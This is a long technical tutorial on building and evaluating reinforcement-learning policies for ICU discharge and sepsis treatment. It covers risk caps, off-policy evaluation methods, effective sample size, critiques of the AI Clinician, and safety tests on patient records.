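The hospital does not allow a discharge recommendation when the predicted risk is above 10%. The patient's estimated risk is 8%, based on two failures in 25 cases, but the 95% upper bound is 23%, which is over the cap. A cap on the estimate lets through patients whose risk is uncertain, so for high-risk groups the builders should apply the cap to the upper bound.

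The hospital requires at least 30 similar discharges, because even with no failures, it takes 29 to bring the upper bound below 10%. There are only 25 for this patient, so the patient fails this test. The minimum can't replace the cap, because a state with 100 discharges and 40 failures would meet the minimum.

**An observation period** requires the policy to recommend discharge in two consecutive 12-hour windows before a patient can leave. It is a version of the "wait-and-see" period that Lejarza and colleagues suggested. The man needed much more oxygen last night, and this morning's recommendation is his first, so he stays until evening. He remains stable and the policy recommends discharge again, so he meets the requirement.

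Because there are still too few discharges of similar patients, the tool makes no recommendation and refers the decision to a clinician. It shows her the 25 discharges, the two failures and the 23% bound. She finds that the patient is too weak to cough properly, which none of the 32 variables records, and keeps him another day. If he had been strong, she could have sent him to the ward that evening.

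### What the limits cost

Each limit also delays discharge for patients who would have been fine without the extra days. The table uses the 1,000 discharges from the start of this section, where the new policy would have 53 failures. It assumes that each extra day lowers a frail patient's risk by 10 percentage points and doesn't change the risk for other patients. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would need to use its own.

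| Limit | Patients delayed | Extra bed-days | Safe discharges missed that day | Failures prevented | Bed-days per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk cap, two-day delay | 40 frail, 57 others | 194 | 83 | 8 | 24 |
| Minimum number, one-day delay | 20 frail, 100 others | 120 | 110 | 2 | 60 |
| Observation for everyone | 50 frail, 950 others | 515 | 947 | 4 | 129 |
| Observation after recent severe illness | 40 frail, 160 others | 115 | 182 | 3.5 | 33 |
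| Referral, one-day delay if the clinician agrees | 12 frail, 10 others | 22 | 18 | 1.2 | 18 |

In both observation rows, half a day of observation shows that ten frail patients are unstable, and they stay another day and a half. Limiting observation to patients who were recently very ill keeps most of the benefit and adds less than a quarter as many bed-days. Referral starts with the same 120 patients as the minimum number, but the clinician releases 98 of them on the same day. It adds few bed-days but requires staff time for 120 assessments, and it assumes that clinicians can recognise most of the frail patients.

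The cost rule counts one failed discharge as equal to 19 days of intensive care, so referral is the only limit it would justify here. The other limits could still be reasonable, because the hospital may decide that a frail patient shouldn't face a 30% risk even if preventing one failure takes 24 bed-days, but someone has to make that decision openly.

### Limits computed from confounded records

A limit based on confounded records can allow unsafe discharges. In the earlier bedside example, 7.5% of the 40 recorded discharges failed, but 25% would fail if all 200 patients left. A 10% cap on the estimated failure rate would let them all leave, even with a required minimum of 30 recorded discharges. Applying the cap to the estimate's upper bound would prevent this, but only because the small sample puts the bound at 18%. With 4,000 recorded discharges and the same failure rate, the bound would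 fall to about 8% and the cap would allow every discharge.

Other methods learn the limits from clinicians' behaviour. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) does this for sepsis and ventilation, and acknowledges that it assumes the clinicians' decisions were optimal. Under limits learned this way, a hospital's bad habits would count as safe.

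Referral is the only one of the four limits that brings in a bedside assessment, but the rule above triggers it only when there are few similar discharges. The bedside example has enough similar discharges, so the tool would recommend discharge without a clinician seeing the patients first. The hospital could also require an assessment when clinicians discharged only a minority of patients with similar records, since the others may have stayed for a reason that nobody wrote down.

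## Estimating the policy's value without trying it on patients

Before a hospital acts on a discharge policy, the policy's developers have to estimate how patients would fare under it, using records that show only how patients fared under clinicians' decisions. This problem is called off-policy evaluation, and *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) discusses it in the context of sepsis.

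The policy's value is hard to estimate because the policy and the clinicians chose differently for some patients. Weighted importance sampling leaves these patients out and gives more weight to others. Fitted Q-evaluation, doubly robust estimation and simulation use a model to estimate what would have happened to them under the policy.

### Reweighting the stays that match

For each past stay $i$, weighted importance sampling compares how likely the new policy $\hat\pi$ and the clinicians' policy $\pi$ were to make the recorded decisions. It multiplies the ratios over all the steps to get a weight, then takes the weighted average of the results:

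$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\hat\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$G_i$ is the total reward of the stay. A discharge policy normally chooses one action per state, so $\hat\pi$ is 1 for that action and 0 for the other. If the clinician's decision differs from the policy's even once, the whole stay gets a weight of zero.

Suppose clinicians discharge 15% of the remaining patients at each 12-hour step, and the new policy discharges everyone at the sixth. A stay matches the new policy only if the clinicians kept the patient for five steps and then discharged them. If nobody dies in the unit, that happens in $0.85^5 \times 0.15$, or about 6.7% of stays. Of 1,000 stays, 933 get zero weight and the other 67 get equal weights, so the estimate is the simple average of those 67. If 10% of them fail, the margin of error is about seven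 percentage points. For a policy that discharges at the tenth step, 3.5% of stays match, and for one that discharges at the twentieth, only 0.7% do.

A patient who dies in the unit at the third step also matches the policy, because it would have kept them there too. If the builders drop such stays, their estimate leaves out deaths that occur while the policy keeps patients in the unit.

The weights also depend on $\pi$, which the builders must estimate. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that badly calibrated estimates can make the result highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task. The errors compound over a long stay. If the true chance of keeping a patient is 85% per step and the estimate is 90%, then after 20 steps the stay gets less than a third of its proper weight.

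*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses a model that imitates the clinicians and mixes in 5% random choices, which keeps every probability above zero. With only two actions, this would raise a 1.5% chance of discharge to 3.9%, so the ratio for that decision would fall from 67 to 25. This makes the estimate steadier but gives too little weight to the rare discharges of very ill patients.

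### When the effective sample size is too small

In practice the weights are unequal. Suppose 60 matching stays have a weight of 15 each, and four more have a weight of 150 each because clinicians discharge only 1.5% of such patients at the last step. Those four stays account for 40% of the total weight, and one failure among them raises the estimated failure rate by ten percentage points. Clinicians made an exception for these four patients, perhaps for a reason the records omit.

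The effective sample size expresses this imbalance as a number of equally weighted stays:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is about 22, although 64 stays match. In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe use it to check how far they can trust a reweighted estimate when a learned policy differs greatly from clinical practice.

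Rhee recommends an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients, and the stroke policy reached only 0.21%. But whether 10% is enough depends on the size of the dataset. Ten percent of 500 stays is 50, which is too few to judge a discharge policy. The table shows what different effective sample sizes allow when about 10% of discharges fail. The last column assumes that 6.7% of stays match and are weighted equally.

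| Effective sample size | Margin of error, in percentage points | Stays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 | 750 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 1,500 |
| 400 | 2.9 | 6,000 |
| 900 | 2.0 | 13,500 |
| 3,500 | 1.0 | 52,600 |

The builders should decide in advance how large a rise in failures they need to detect, and stop if the effective sample size is too small to detect it. To detect a rise of two percentage points, they would need an effective sample size of at least 900. Even all 36,230 discharges in the MIMIC-III data would be too few to detect a rise of one point. If the effective sample size is below 100, the analysis should stop in every case, because a policy that raised failures from 10% to 15% could go unnoticed.

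The effective sample size can be large even when the estimate leaves out a whole group of patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are very ill, the clinicians kept all of them at the first step, and the policy would discharge them at once. Their weights are all zero, so the estimate describes only the other 900. In theory the average weight $w_i$ should be 1, and here it would fall to about 0.9, but with weights as large as 15, chance alone can move the average of 1,000 stays by that much. It's more reliable to count, state by state, the patients for whom no clinician made the decision the policy recommends.

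Evaluators should also repeat the whole calculation for the patients most at risk. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports such a test on 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV. The researchers defined four signs of a complex case and compared the policy with the clinicians separately for each sign, using patients who showed it at least 20% of the time. They resampled the patients 10,000 times to calculate the confidence interval. Resampling measures the uncertainty in the available stays, but it adds no data about discharges that never took place.

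### Filling in the missing outcomes

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a network much as Q-learning does, but for a policy that stays fixed. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \hat\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

This target uses the Q-value of the action the policy would take in the next state, whereas Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in that state. After training, the policy's estimated value is the average of its Q-values in the patients' first states.

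Every stay contributes to the estimate, including those where the clinicians' actions don't match the policy's, but the network's values for actions that clinicians never took in a given state are guesses. In the earlier example of the very ill patient, a network valued discharge at −3.8 when its true value was −22.8. If the policy sends 5% of patients to the ward in that condition, the same error makes the estimate of its average value too high by 0.95, or nearly half a day of intensive care per patient.

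Doubly robust estimation starts with the network's predictions and corrects them wherever the recorded results differ:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big[ \hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_t \gamma^t w_{i,t} \big( r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) \big) \Big]$$

$\hat V(s)$ is the predicted value of state $s$ under the policy, and $w_{i,t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$. Suppose 100 patients are in one state, the policy would discharge all of them, and clinicians discharged 20. The network predicts that 5% of discharges will fail, which would be one of the 20, but three failed. Each of the 20 patients has a weight of 5, so the correction is $5 \times (3-1)/100$, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimated failure rate from 5% to 15%.

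The method is right on average if either the network or the estimate of the clinicians' policy is right, but it can be wrong if both are wrong. It can also give impossible results. Suppose clinicians discharge only 2% of patients in the state, the network predicts a 20% failure rate, and by chance three patients in a sample of 100 were discharged and did well. Each of the three has a weight of 50, so the correction lowers the estimated failure rate by 30 percentage points, from 20% to −10%.

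Weighted doubly robust estimation divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This brings the estimate to 0%, which is possible but now comes entirely from three patients. Capping the weights at 10 gives 14%, which depends mostly on the network. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports doubly robust estimates with capped ratios and a second analysis without the cap, so readers can see how much the cap changes the results.

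The fourth method, simulation, estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to simulate patients. At each step, the computer applies the policy and draws the patient's next state at random. When the patient leaves, it draws a success or a failure. The average outcome over many runs is the estimate of the policy's value.

Testing a policy with the same probabilities used to compute it is a serious mistake. In the earlier example of 400 identical states, the model used to compute the policy predicted a 7% failure rate when the true rate was 13%, and a simulation from that model would give 7% again. Probabilities estimated from separate patients would give 13% on average, because the luck that lowered the first estimate would not carry over to their records.

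Using records from separate patients at the same hospital doesn't remove confounding, though. In the bedside example, even with accurate fitting and enough records, all four methods would estimate a 7.5% failure rate for discharging everyone, when the true rate is 25%.

### Several estimates of the same policy

Because each method fails in its own way, researchers often report more than one. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* uses all four. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, tested one policy with three:

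| Method | New policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

Each method estimates a higher value for the new policy than for the clinicians' policy. But the clinicians' value is simply the average result of their own patients, and the methods' estimates of it range from 8.60 to 17.76, a spread about 14 times the largest claimed gain. The methods may have used different scales or discounting. Unless something like that explains the spread, at least one method is badly wrong about the clinicians' policy, whose results are known, so its estimate for the new policy is weak evidence.

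Two estimates can also agree because they share inputs. In the study of language-model policies for sepsis, the doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation use the same action probabilities, so an error in those probabilities would affect both. The researchers did take some useful precautions. They trained the evaluation networks separately from the network that helped choose the treatments, averaged three evaluation networks for each policy, and estimated the clinicians' policy without using any test outcomes.

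The estimates are often too uncertain to distinguish between the candidate policies. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis on blood-pressure drugs, compares imitation of clinicians, conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning. The estimates from both weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation varied widely, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

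### The results for the discharge policy

Lejarza and colleagues evaluated their discharge policy mainly by simulation. They split the data at random into training and test sets 50 times, and each time recomputed the 400 states and the policy. They followed each test stay until the policy and the clinicians disagreed, either because the policy would have discharged the patient earlier or kept a patient whom the clinicians discharged. From that point they simulated 100 continuations of the stay. They took the transition probabilities from the test set, which keeps chance patterns in the training set from inflating the policy's estimated value. They resampled the test stays 2,000 times to get confidence bounds.

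With the penalty $g(UD)$ at about 2, the average stay was 0.88 days shorter than under the clinicians, and unsuccessful discharges were 2.00 percentage points fewer. With $g(UD)$ at about 3, the average stay was 2.4 days longer than under the clinicians, and unsuccessful discharges were 2.83 points fewer. All four differences had p-values below 0.001. In tests on five models with the higher penalty, the upper bound on the policy's cost averaged 16.17, below the average lower bound of 18.36 on the clinicians' cost.

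The test set left out every patient who died in hospital, including those for whom the policy would have recommended discharge. This weakens the evidence from these apparently strong results, even the first pair, where patients gain on both measures. The exclusion also removed the hedge from the evaluation, because it left no hospital deaths to count as failed discharges. In the earlier state with two failures in 40 discharges and 20 deaths, the hedge put the risk at 37%, and at the lower penalty the policy would still discharge a patient who cannot improve. The evaluation would put the risk of that discharge at about 5%.

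The percentage of unsuccessful discharges also seems to cover only the patients whom the policy discharged. Lejarza and colleagues note that it became erratic at high penalties because so few patients were left to average. Suppose 900 patients have an 8% risk and 100 have a 30% risk. If clinicians discharge them all, 10.2% fail. A policy that discharges only the 900 has a failure rate of 8%, which is 2.2 points lower even if the policy helps nobody, because the figure excludes what later happens to the other 100.

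To rule out an effect of discharging fewer patients, Lejarza and colleagues compared the policy with one that discharged the same number of patients chosen at random. The random policy's discharges failed about as often as the clinicians'. The comparison shows that the policy can identify riskier patients, as a readmission score can, but not that keeping them in intensive care for a few more days made them safer. Lejarza and colleagues also do not explain which outcome they assigned to patients whom the policy would have discharged earlier than the clinicians did. If they used the outcome after the actual, later discharge, the comparison left out any added risk of leaving early.

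The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Raising the penalty adds 3.28 days to the average stay and prevents 0.83 more failures per 100 patients, or about 395 extra days of intensive care for each failure prevented. But the higher penalty treats a failure as equivalent to only 28.5 days. A policy computed with that penalty should not add so many days per failure prevented, unless the failure percentage leaves out most of the failures the policy prevents, or a few simulated patients stay so long that discounting gives their later days little weight.

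A different weakness of the cost comparison is that any error in the simulation affects only the policy's costs, part of which were simulated, while the clinicians' costs came directly from the records. The rate of unsuccessful discharge was also the part of the model that fitted new data worst, with an $R^2$ of 0.845. With $g(UD) = 3$, a discharge with failure risk $p$ costs $57p$. If the simulation underestimated the risk of the policy's discharges by four percentage points on average, the gap between the policy's cost of 16.17 and the clinicians' 18.36 would close. If those discharges came on the fifth day, it would take about six points, because later costs are discounted. In the bedside example, confounding alone produced an error of 17.5 points.

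The confidence bounds don't cover errors of this kind. In the published procedure, the researchers estimated the transition probabilities once per test set and then resampled only the stays, so the bounds omit most of the uncertainty about the failure rates. The 50 splits also reuse the same patients, so the p-values are too small if the researchers calculated them as if the splits were independent.

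Lejarza and colleagues repeated the cost comparison with 350 and 450 states and concluded that the advantage was fairly robust. The policy did better each time, but the gap between the bounds grew from 1.60 to 2.19 to 2.70 as the number of states rose, so the size of the advantage depends on the number of states chosen for the model.

All five authors were employees or contractors of Dascena, a company that developed machine-learning tools for hospitals. They call the policy a proof of concept that isn't ready for use. Their results justify further tests, but the reported drop in unsuccessful discharges does not reliably predict what would happen to patients.

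### Picking the best of many policies

Developers can also use off-policy evaluation to choose among candidate policies before anyone tests one. A developer may train hundreds of versions with different penalties and network sizes. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) studied how well off-policy evaluation ranks such candidates. According to Rhee's summary, the ranking by fitted Q-evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was below 0.3 when policies were ranked by the Q-values from their own training, and in the stroke data such Q-values gave estimated gains 5 to 131 times larger than fitted Q-evaluation did.

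A good ranking can identify the best candidate policy even if every candidate is worse than the clinicians. The ranking may also depend on how the researchers set up the problem. *Position* (2024), a critique of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance changed considerably with the evaluation method and the definition of the decision problem. In some cases, a random policy did better than the learned ones.

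Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues tested whether good policies still score well when the reward changes (*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, 2024). They used data from 1,118 ICU admissions of ventilated Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands. The policies set the oxygen concentration and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. The reward combined short-term changes in breathing with a final score for survival, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. They trained policies with six different weightings of the two parts, then scored each policy under the five weightings it had not been trained on.

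They trained 69,120 models. Each also had a restricted version that could change each setting by only one level at a time, which brought the total to 138,240 policies. In the first evaluation, 17,182 policies performed well, but 44% of those fell short under the other weightings, leaving about 9,600.

This is an easy way to reject policies that depend on one arbitrary weighting, and it would suit discharge. Developers could compute a policy with $g(UD) = 2$ and see whether it still beats the clinicians when the penalty for a failure is halved or doubled. But every test uses the same records and evaluation method, so a policy whose estimated value is inflated by confounding can pass them all.

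Searching through so many candidates also brings back the optimizer's curse. If 138,240 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would exceed that policy's true value by more than four standard errors. Many of the policies are similar, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The builders should set aside some patients' data before the search and use it only once, to evaluate the chosen policy.

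### Simulated patients

In a simulator, developers can let the policy make every decision and observe the result, so they know its true value there. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a sepsis simulator built from MIMIC-III. Earlier medical simulators, such as EpiCare, ICU-Sepsis and DTR-Bench, move in fixed time steps, but MedGym can advance a patient by any length of time. It combines simple equations of physiology with a neural network that learns what the equations leave out, and it adds more random variation over longer intervals.

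The simulated patient has six measurements and receives three treatments. The reward depends on a version of the SOFA score, with a penalty for using blood-pressure drugs. Blood lactate is a separate measure of safety. Researchers can test a policy on simulated patients that were not used to train it.

MedGym can also generate a fixed set of records from a known policy, which lets researchers test the evaluation methods themselves. They can train a new policy on those records, estimate its value, and then run it in the simulator to see how far off the estimate was. Frost and colleagues exposed the misleading estimates in their diabetes trial this way.

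Developers of a discharge policy could write a small simulator with known failure rates and a variable for how the patient looks at the bedside. The simulated clinicians would see this variable, but the records would omit it. By increasing this variable's effect, the developers could find the point at which their own evaluation method would lead them to approve harmful policies.

A simulator gives a policy's true value only for simulated patients. Wang and colleagues fit each patient's model to that patient's records alone. A patient who always received high doses provides no data on the effects of low doses, so the model's predictions for low doses depend on its equations and network. MedGym also has no discharge decision, ward or readmissions. When a simulator is built from the same confounded records as the policy, the policy's success in it is only a simulation estimate, like the one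 Lejarza and colleagues made.

### What a report of results must contain

A hospital that is considering a discharge policy should be able to find the following in the builders' report:

- The number of patients in the test set, how many died in the unit, and how the analysis treated them.
- Deaths, readmissions and length of stay as separate results for every patient in the test set, including those the policy would still be keeping when the clinicians discharged them.
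- The clinicians' actual results next to what each method of evaluation gives for the clinicians. If a method can't reproduce the known results, the builders should not use it for the policy.
- At least one estimate from reweighting and one from a model, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the model. If the effective sample size is too small for reweighting, the report should say so and give no reweighted estimate.
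- The effective sample size for all patients and for high-risk patients, and the number of patients for whom no clinician made the recommended decision.
- The strength of hidden factor that would cancel the claimed benefit.
- Results for simple alternatives, such as imitating the clinicians, discharging at random, or discharging everyone below a fixed readmission risk.
- How many policies, rewards and state definitions the builders tried, and which patients they used to choose among them.
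- Who paid for the work, and who would profit from the policy's use.

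## Searching the policy for dangerous recommendations

A policy can beat clinicians on average and still give dangerous advice to some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports a policy whose estimated value over all test patients was 2.97 points above the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). In cases where the viable treatments varied widely, the policy's estimated value was 1.43 points below theirs (95% interval −4.21 to 1.83). That shortfall could be chance, but the drop relative to other cases probably isn't (p = 0.026). Park and colleagues note a similar conflict across sepsis research, where policies score well on old records but clinicians often find the recommendations spurious. Developers have to look at individual recommendations to find the patients behind such results.

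### Discharge recommended for patients who later died

The most direct evidence on discharge comes from Lejarza and colleagues, whose policy recommended discharge for some patients who improved briefly and later died in hospital. It did so with $g(UD)$ set to 3, the more cautious of the two settings they highlight.

A figure in the paper's supplement shows the average death rate of the states these patients passed through. This rate was higher than for survivors before the recommendation, almost the same when it was made, and much higher afterwards. Clinicians had kept these patients in the hospital, so the records show this deterioration directly, without a simulation.

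The figure doesn't measure how common the error is. Everyone in the first group died, so they were bound to get worse at some point. A hospital needs to know what share of the policy's discharge recommendations are for patients who later die in hospital. If a policy recommends discharge for 6,000 patients who survive their stay and 300 who later die, that share is about 5%. A clinician should also read those 300 records, because a death the next day is much stronger evidence of a bad recommendation than a death from an infection caught three weeks later.

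The policy makes this error because it considers only a patient's current state, not earlier ones. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state this morning. Ninety arrived from healthier states and have a 4% risk of a failed discharge, while ten were critically ill yesterday and have a 40% risk. The average risk is 7.6%, so with $g(UD) = 3$ the estimated cost of discharge is 4.3 for every patient. The policy therefore discharges all 100 unless another half-day would bring the average risk below about 6.2%. For the ten who were critically ill, the true cost of discharge is 22.8, more than the cost of keeping them forever.

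A long stay makes the error more likely, because looking well in a single 12-hour window is enough for a patient to be discharged. If a sick patient has a 5% chance of looking well in any one window, the chance of this happening at least once in ten days is 64%.

Lejarza and colleagues propose a "wait-and-see" period, which would help. Requiring two good windows in a row would cut the 64% to about 5% if good windows occurred independently, but real improvements last longer than one window, so the benefit would be smaller. They also suggest a model in which the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. The 400 states form 160,000 possible pairs of present and previous state, but the data contain only 36,230 discharges, so most pairs would have no discharges.

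### The AI Clinician

Researchers have argued most about the individual recommendations of the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the system, which was built to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

Komorowski and colleagues took 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III and described each patient with 48 variables in 4-hour steps, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They sorted these steps into 750 states with k-means clustering, the method Lejarza and colleagues later used for discharge. Five levels of each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if not. They computed 500 policies from different clusterings of 80% of the data and used the other 20% to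 choose the one with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where the outcome was death in hospital.

In that test, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Ignoring discounting, this would mean that deaths fell from about 22% to 8%, although the researchers note that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years. The policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The researchers concluded that the policy's treatments were on average "reliably higher" in value than the clinicians', and called for trials.

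The result on matching doses is weaker than it looks. Most patients received no vasopressors most of the time, so in many of the matches both doses were probably zero. Patients who need no vasopressors are less ill. A dose can be far above the recommendation only if clinicians are giving a lot of the drug, which they do for the sickest patients.

### Objections about individual patients

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) started from an odd published result, that a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They did not yet have the original code, so they rebuilt the method with 1-hour steps, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors.

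Their version also scored above the clinicians. They then plotted its advice for one patient, hour by hour. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment.

Jeter and colleagues blame the evaluation method, reweighting, which largely ignores stays where the policy's recommendations differ from what the clinicians did. If clinicians treat a very sick patient correctly and the patient still dies, the death counts against the clinicians. It doesn't count against a policy that would have withheld treatment, because the stay drops out of that policy's score. A policy can therefore score well even if it would undertreat the most severely ill patients.

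They also object to the 4-hour steps, because averaging over each step can hide a collapse in blood pressure that vasopressors quickly corrected. The policy could then learn to give vasopressors to people whose blood pressure is normal. The reward depends only on survival, so the policy is not directly rewarded for correcting low blood pressure.

### The reply

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a small, unusual group of patients and had "cherry-picked" the patient they plotted. That patient's own clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, which suggests they had a reason that the data didn't record. Komorowski and colleagues also defended the reward,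 because several trials had found that better short-term readings can accompany worse survival.

These are fair points, and one patient in a rebuilt model is weak evidence about the original. The reply is less convincing about the no-drug policy. It explains that reweighting scores this policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. It argues that the AI Clinician can't benefit similarly because it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. But the AI Clinician's score also comes mainly from stretches of care where clinicians agreed with it. The patients in those stretches may not be the healthiest, but they aren't a representative sample either.

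As evidence of safety, Komorowski and colleagues report that the policy could choose only among actions that clinicians took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. An equal share among the 25 possible actions would be 4%, so a figure of 5% or less doesn't prove that the recommendation is bad. Still, the other 237 states, nearly a third, would be a sensible place to start reading patient records.

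The two groups partly agree about interpretability. The 2018 paper ranked the variables that best predicted when the policy would give each drug, found the ranking sensible, and called the policy's decisions interpretable. Jeter and colleagues objected that a ranking over all patients can't explain any single recommendation, and the reply accepts this. Lejarza and colleagues use a similar ranking to argue that their discharge policy is interpretable, but the ranking would not have revealed the policy's recommendations for patients who later died.

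The reply acknowledges that the model may have learned some incorrect decisions and that it was far from ready for clinical use. Neither group counted how often the original policy recommended leaving dangerously low blood pressure untreated.

### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Three of the five researchers who published the AI Clinician later worked with safety engineers to count its dangerous recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method that starts with what could go wrong in the whole system and uses that to set requirements for the learned part. Expert clinicians named four hazards: leaving low blood pressure untreated, raising blood pressure that is already high, leaving a patient short of fluid, and giving fluid to a patient who already has too much. The researchers turned each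 hazard into a scenario they could check against the records, which contained 984,269 decision points.

| Unsafe scenario | Decision points at risk | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and almost no fluid, with mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressors, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with pressure of 55 or less and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
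| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure, over 10 litres already accumulated and high pressure in the central veins | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The definitions of an unsafe decision have no agreed cut-offs, so the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressures. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians in every scenario except the third, where the difference could be due to chance. Across all four scenarios, the clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079, about 6.6% fewer.

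This is better evidence than one patient's chart, and it counts against the claim that the original policy undertreated low blood pressure more than clinicians did. But clinicians gave almost no treatment in more than half of the first scenario's cases, so a policy could treat more often than they did and still leave many patients untreated.

Some of the clinicians' decisions that were labelled unsafe were probably not mistakes. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores, perhaps because those patients were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues add that some patients were at the end of life, despite efforts to exclude them, and that others had a medical reason for unusual treatment, such as a brain haemorrhage that calls for high blood pressure. They did not examine whether the decisions labelled unsafe led to worse outcomes.

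They then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The new policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians, and recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. The improvement is modest, and the researchers measured it on the same records they had used for training.

According to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Festor and Komorowski, the original safety concern was that no hard rule stopped the policy from making obviously dangerous decisions. A penalty discourages such decisions but doesn't rule them out. Grouping patients into states may also have limited the gain from the penalty. If a state includes patients with blood pressures of 52 and 60, the policy must give both the same treatment, so it can't avoid the first scenario without also changing the treatment of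 patients outside that scenario.

Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was 0. If these figures use the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients died, and 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, but in fact fewer than a quarter did. The values are therefore poor evidence about performance, and the counts are more useful.

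### Writing tests for discharge

Liu and colleagues suggest a simple first check for a sepsis policy, whether it recommends more intensive treatment for sicker patients, as clinicians do. Builders of a discharge policy can do the same by sorting patients by severity and checking whether the policy recommends discharge less often as severity rises. If it doesn't, they should fix that before looking for subtler problems.

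Next, they ask ICU and ward clinicians which discharges would worry them, then turn each answer into a test on the data. The examples below are illustrations, and each hospital's clinicians would need to choose their own hazards and cut-offs.

| Hazard | Test: the policy recommends discharge and... | What the state of Lejarza and colleagues contains |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure not yet stable | the last vasopressor dose was less than 24 hours ago | doses in the present window only |
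| Brief improvement | the patient was in a state with a death rate above 20% in the past day | nothing about earlier states |
| Rising need for oxygen | the oxygen share is at least 10 points higher than a day ago | the present level only |
| Falling consciousness | the coma score has dropped by two points or more in a day | the present score only |
| Arrival on a thinly staffed ward | it is between 10 pm and 7 am | no time of day |

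All five tests use information that is missing from the policy's state, so the builders should run them on the original record. A test that used only the state would miss the same dangers that the policy misses.

The policy's builders should test it on patients whose data was not used in training, including those who died in hospital. For each stay, they count only the policy's first discharge recommendation, since the patient would then have left. Clinicians can also discharge a patient only once per ICU stay, so the policy's count can be compared with theirs. If the clinicians discharged a patient before the policy recommended it, the record ends there, and the builders should report that stay separately instead of counting it as safe. They then break down the counts by severity and by patient group, such as age or chronic illness.

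### One test with invented counts

Suppose 1,200 test patients came off vasopressors in intensive care. The builders group them by SOFA score at the last dose, then count how many in each group the clinicians discharged within 24 hours of that dose and how many the policy would have discharged in that time.

| SOFA score | Patients | Discharged by clinicians | Discharged by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
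| 0–4 | 700 | 56 (8.0%) | 21 (3.0%) |
| 5–8 | 350 | 14 (4.0%) | 14 (4.0%) |
| 9 or more | 150 | 2 (1.3%) | 18 (12.0%) |
| All | 1,200 | 72 (6.0%) | 53 (4.4%) |

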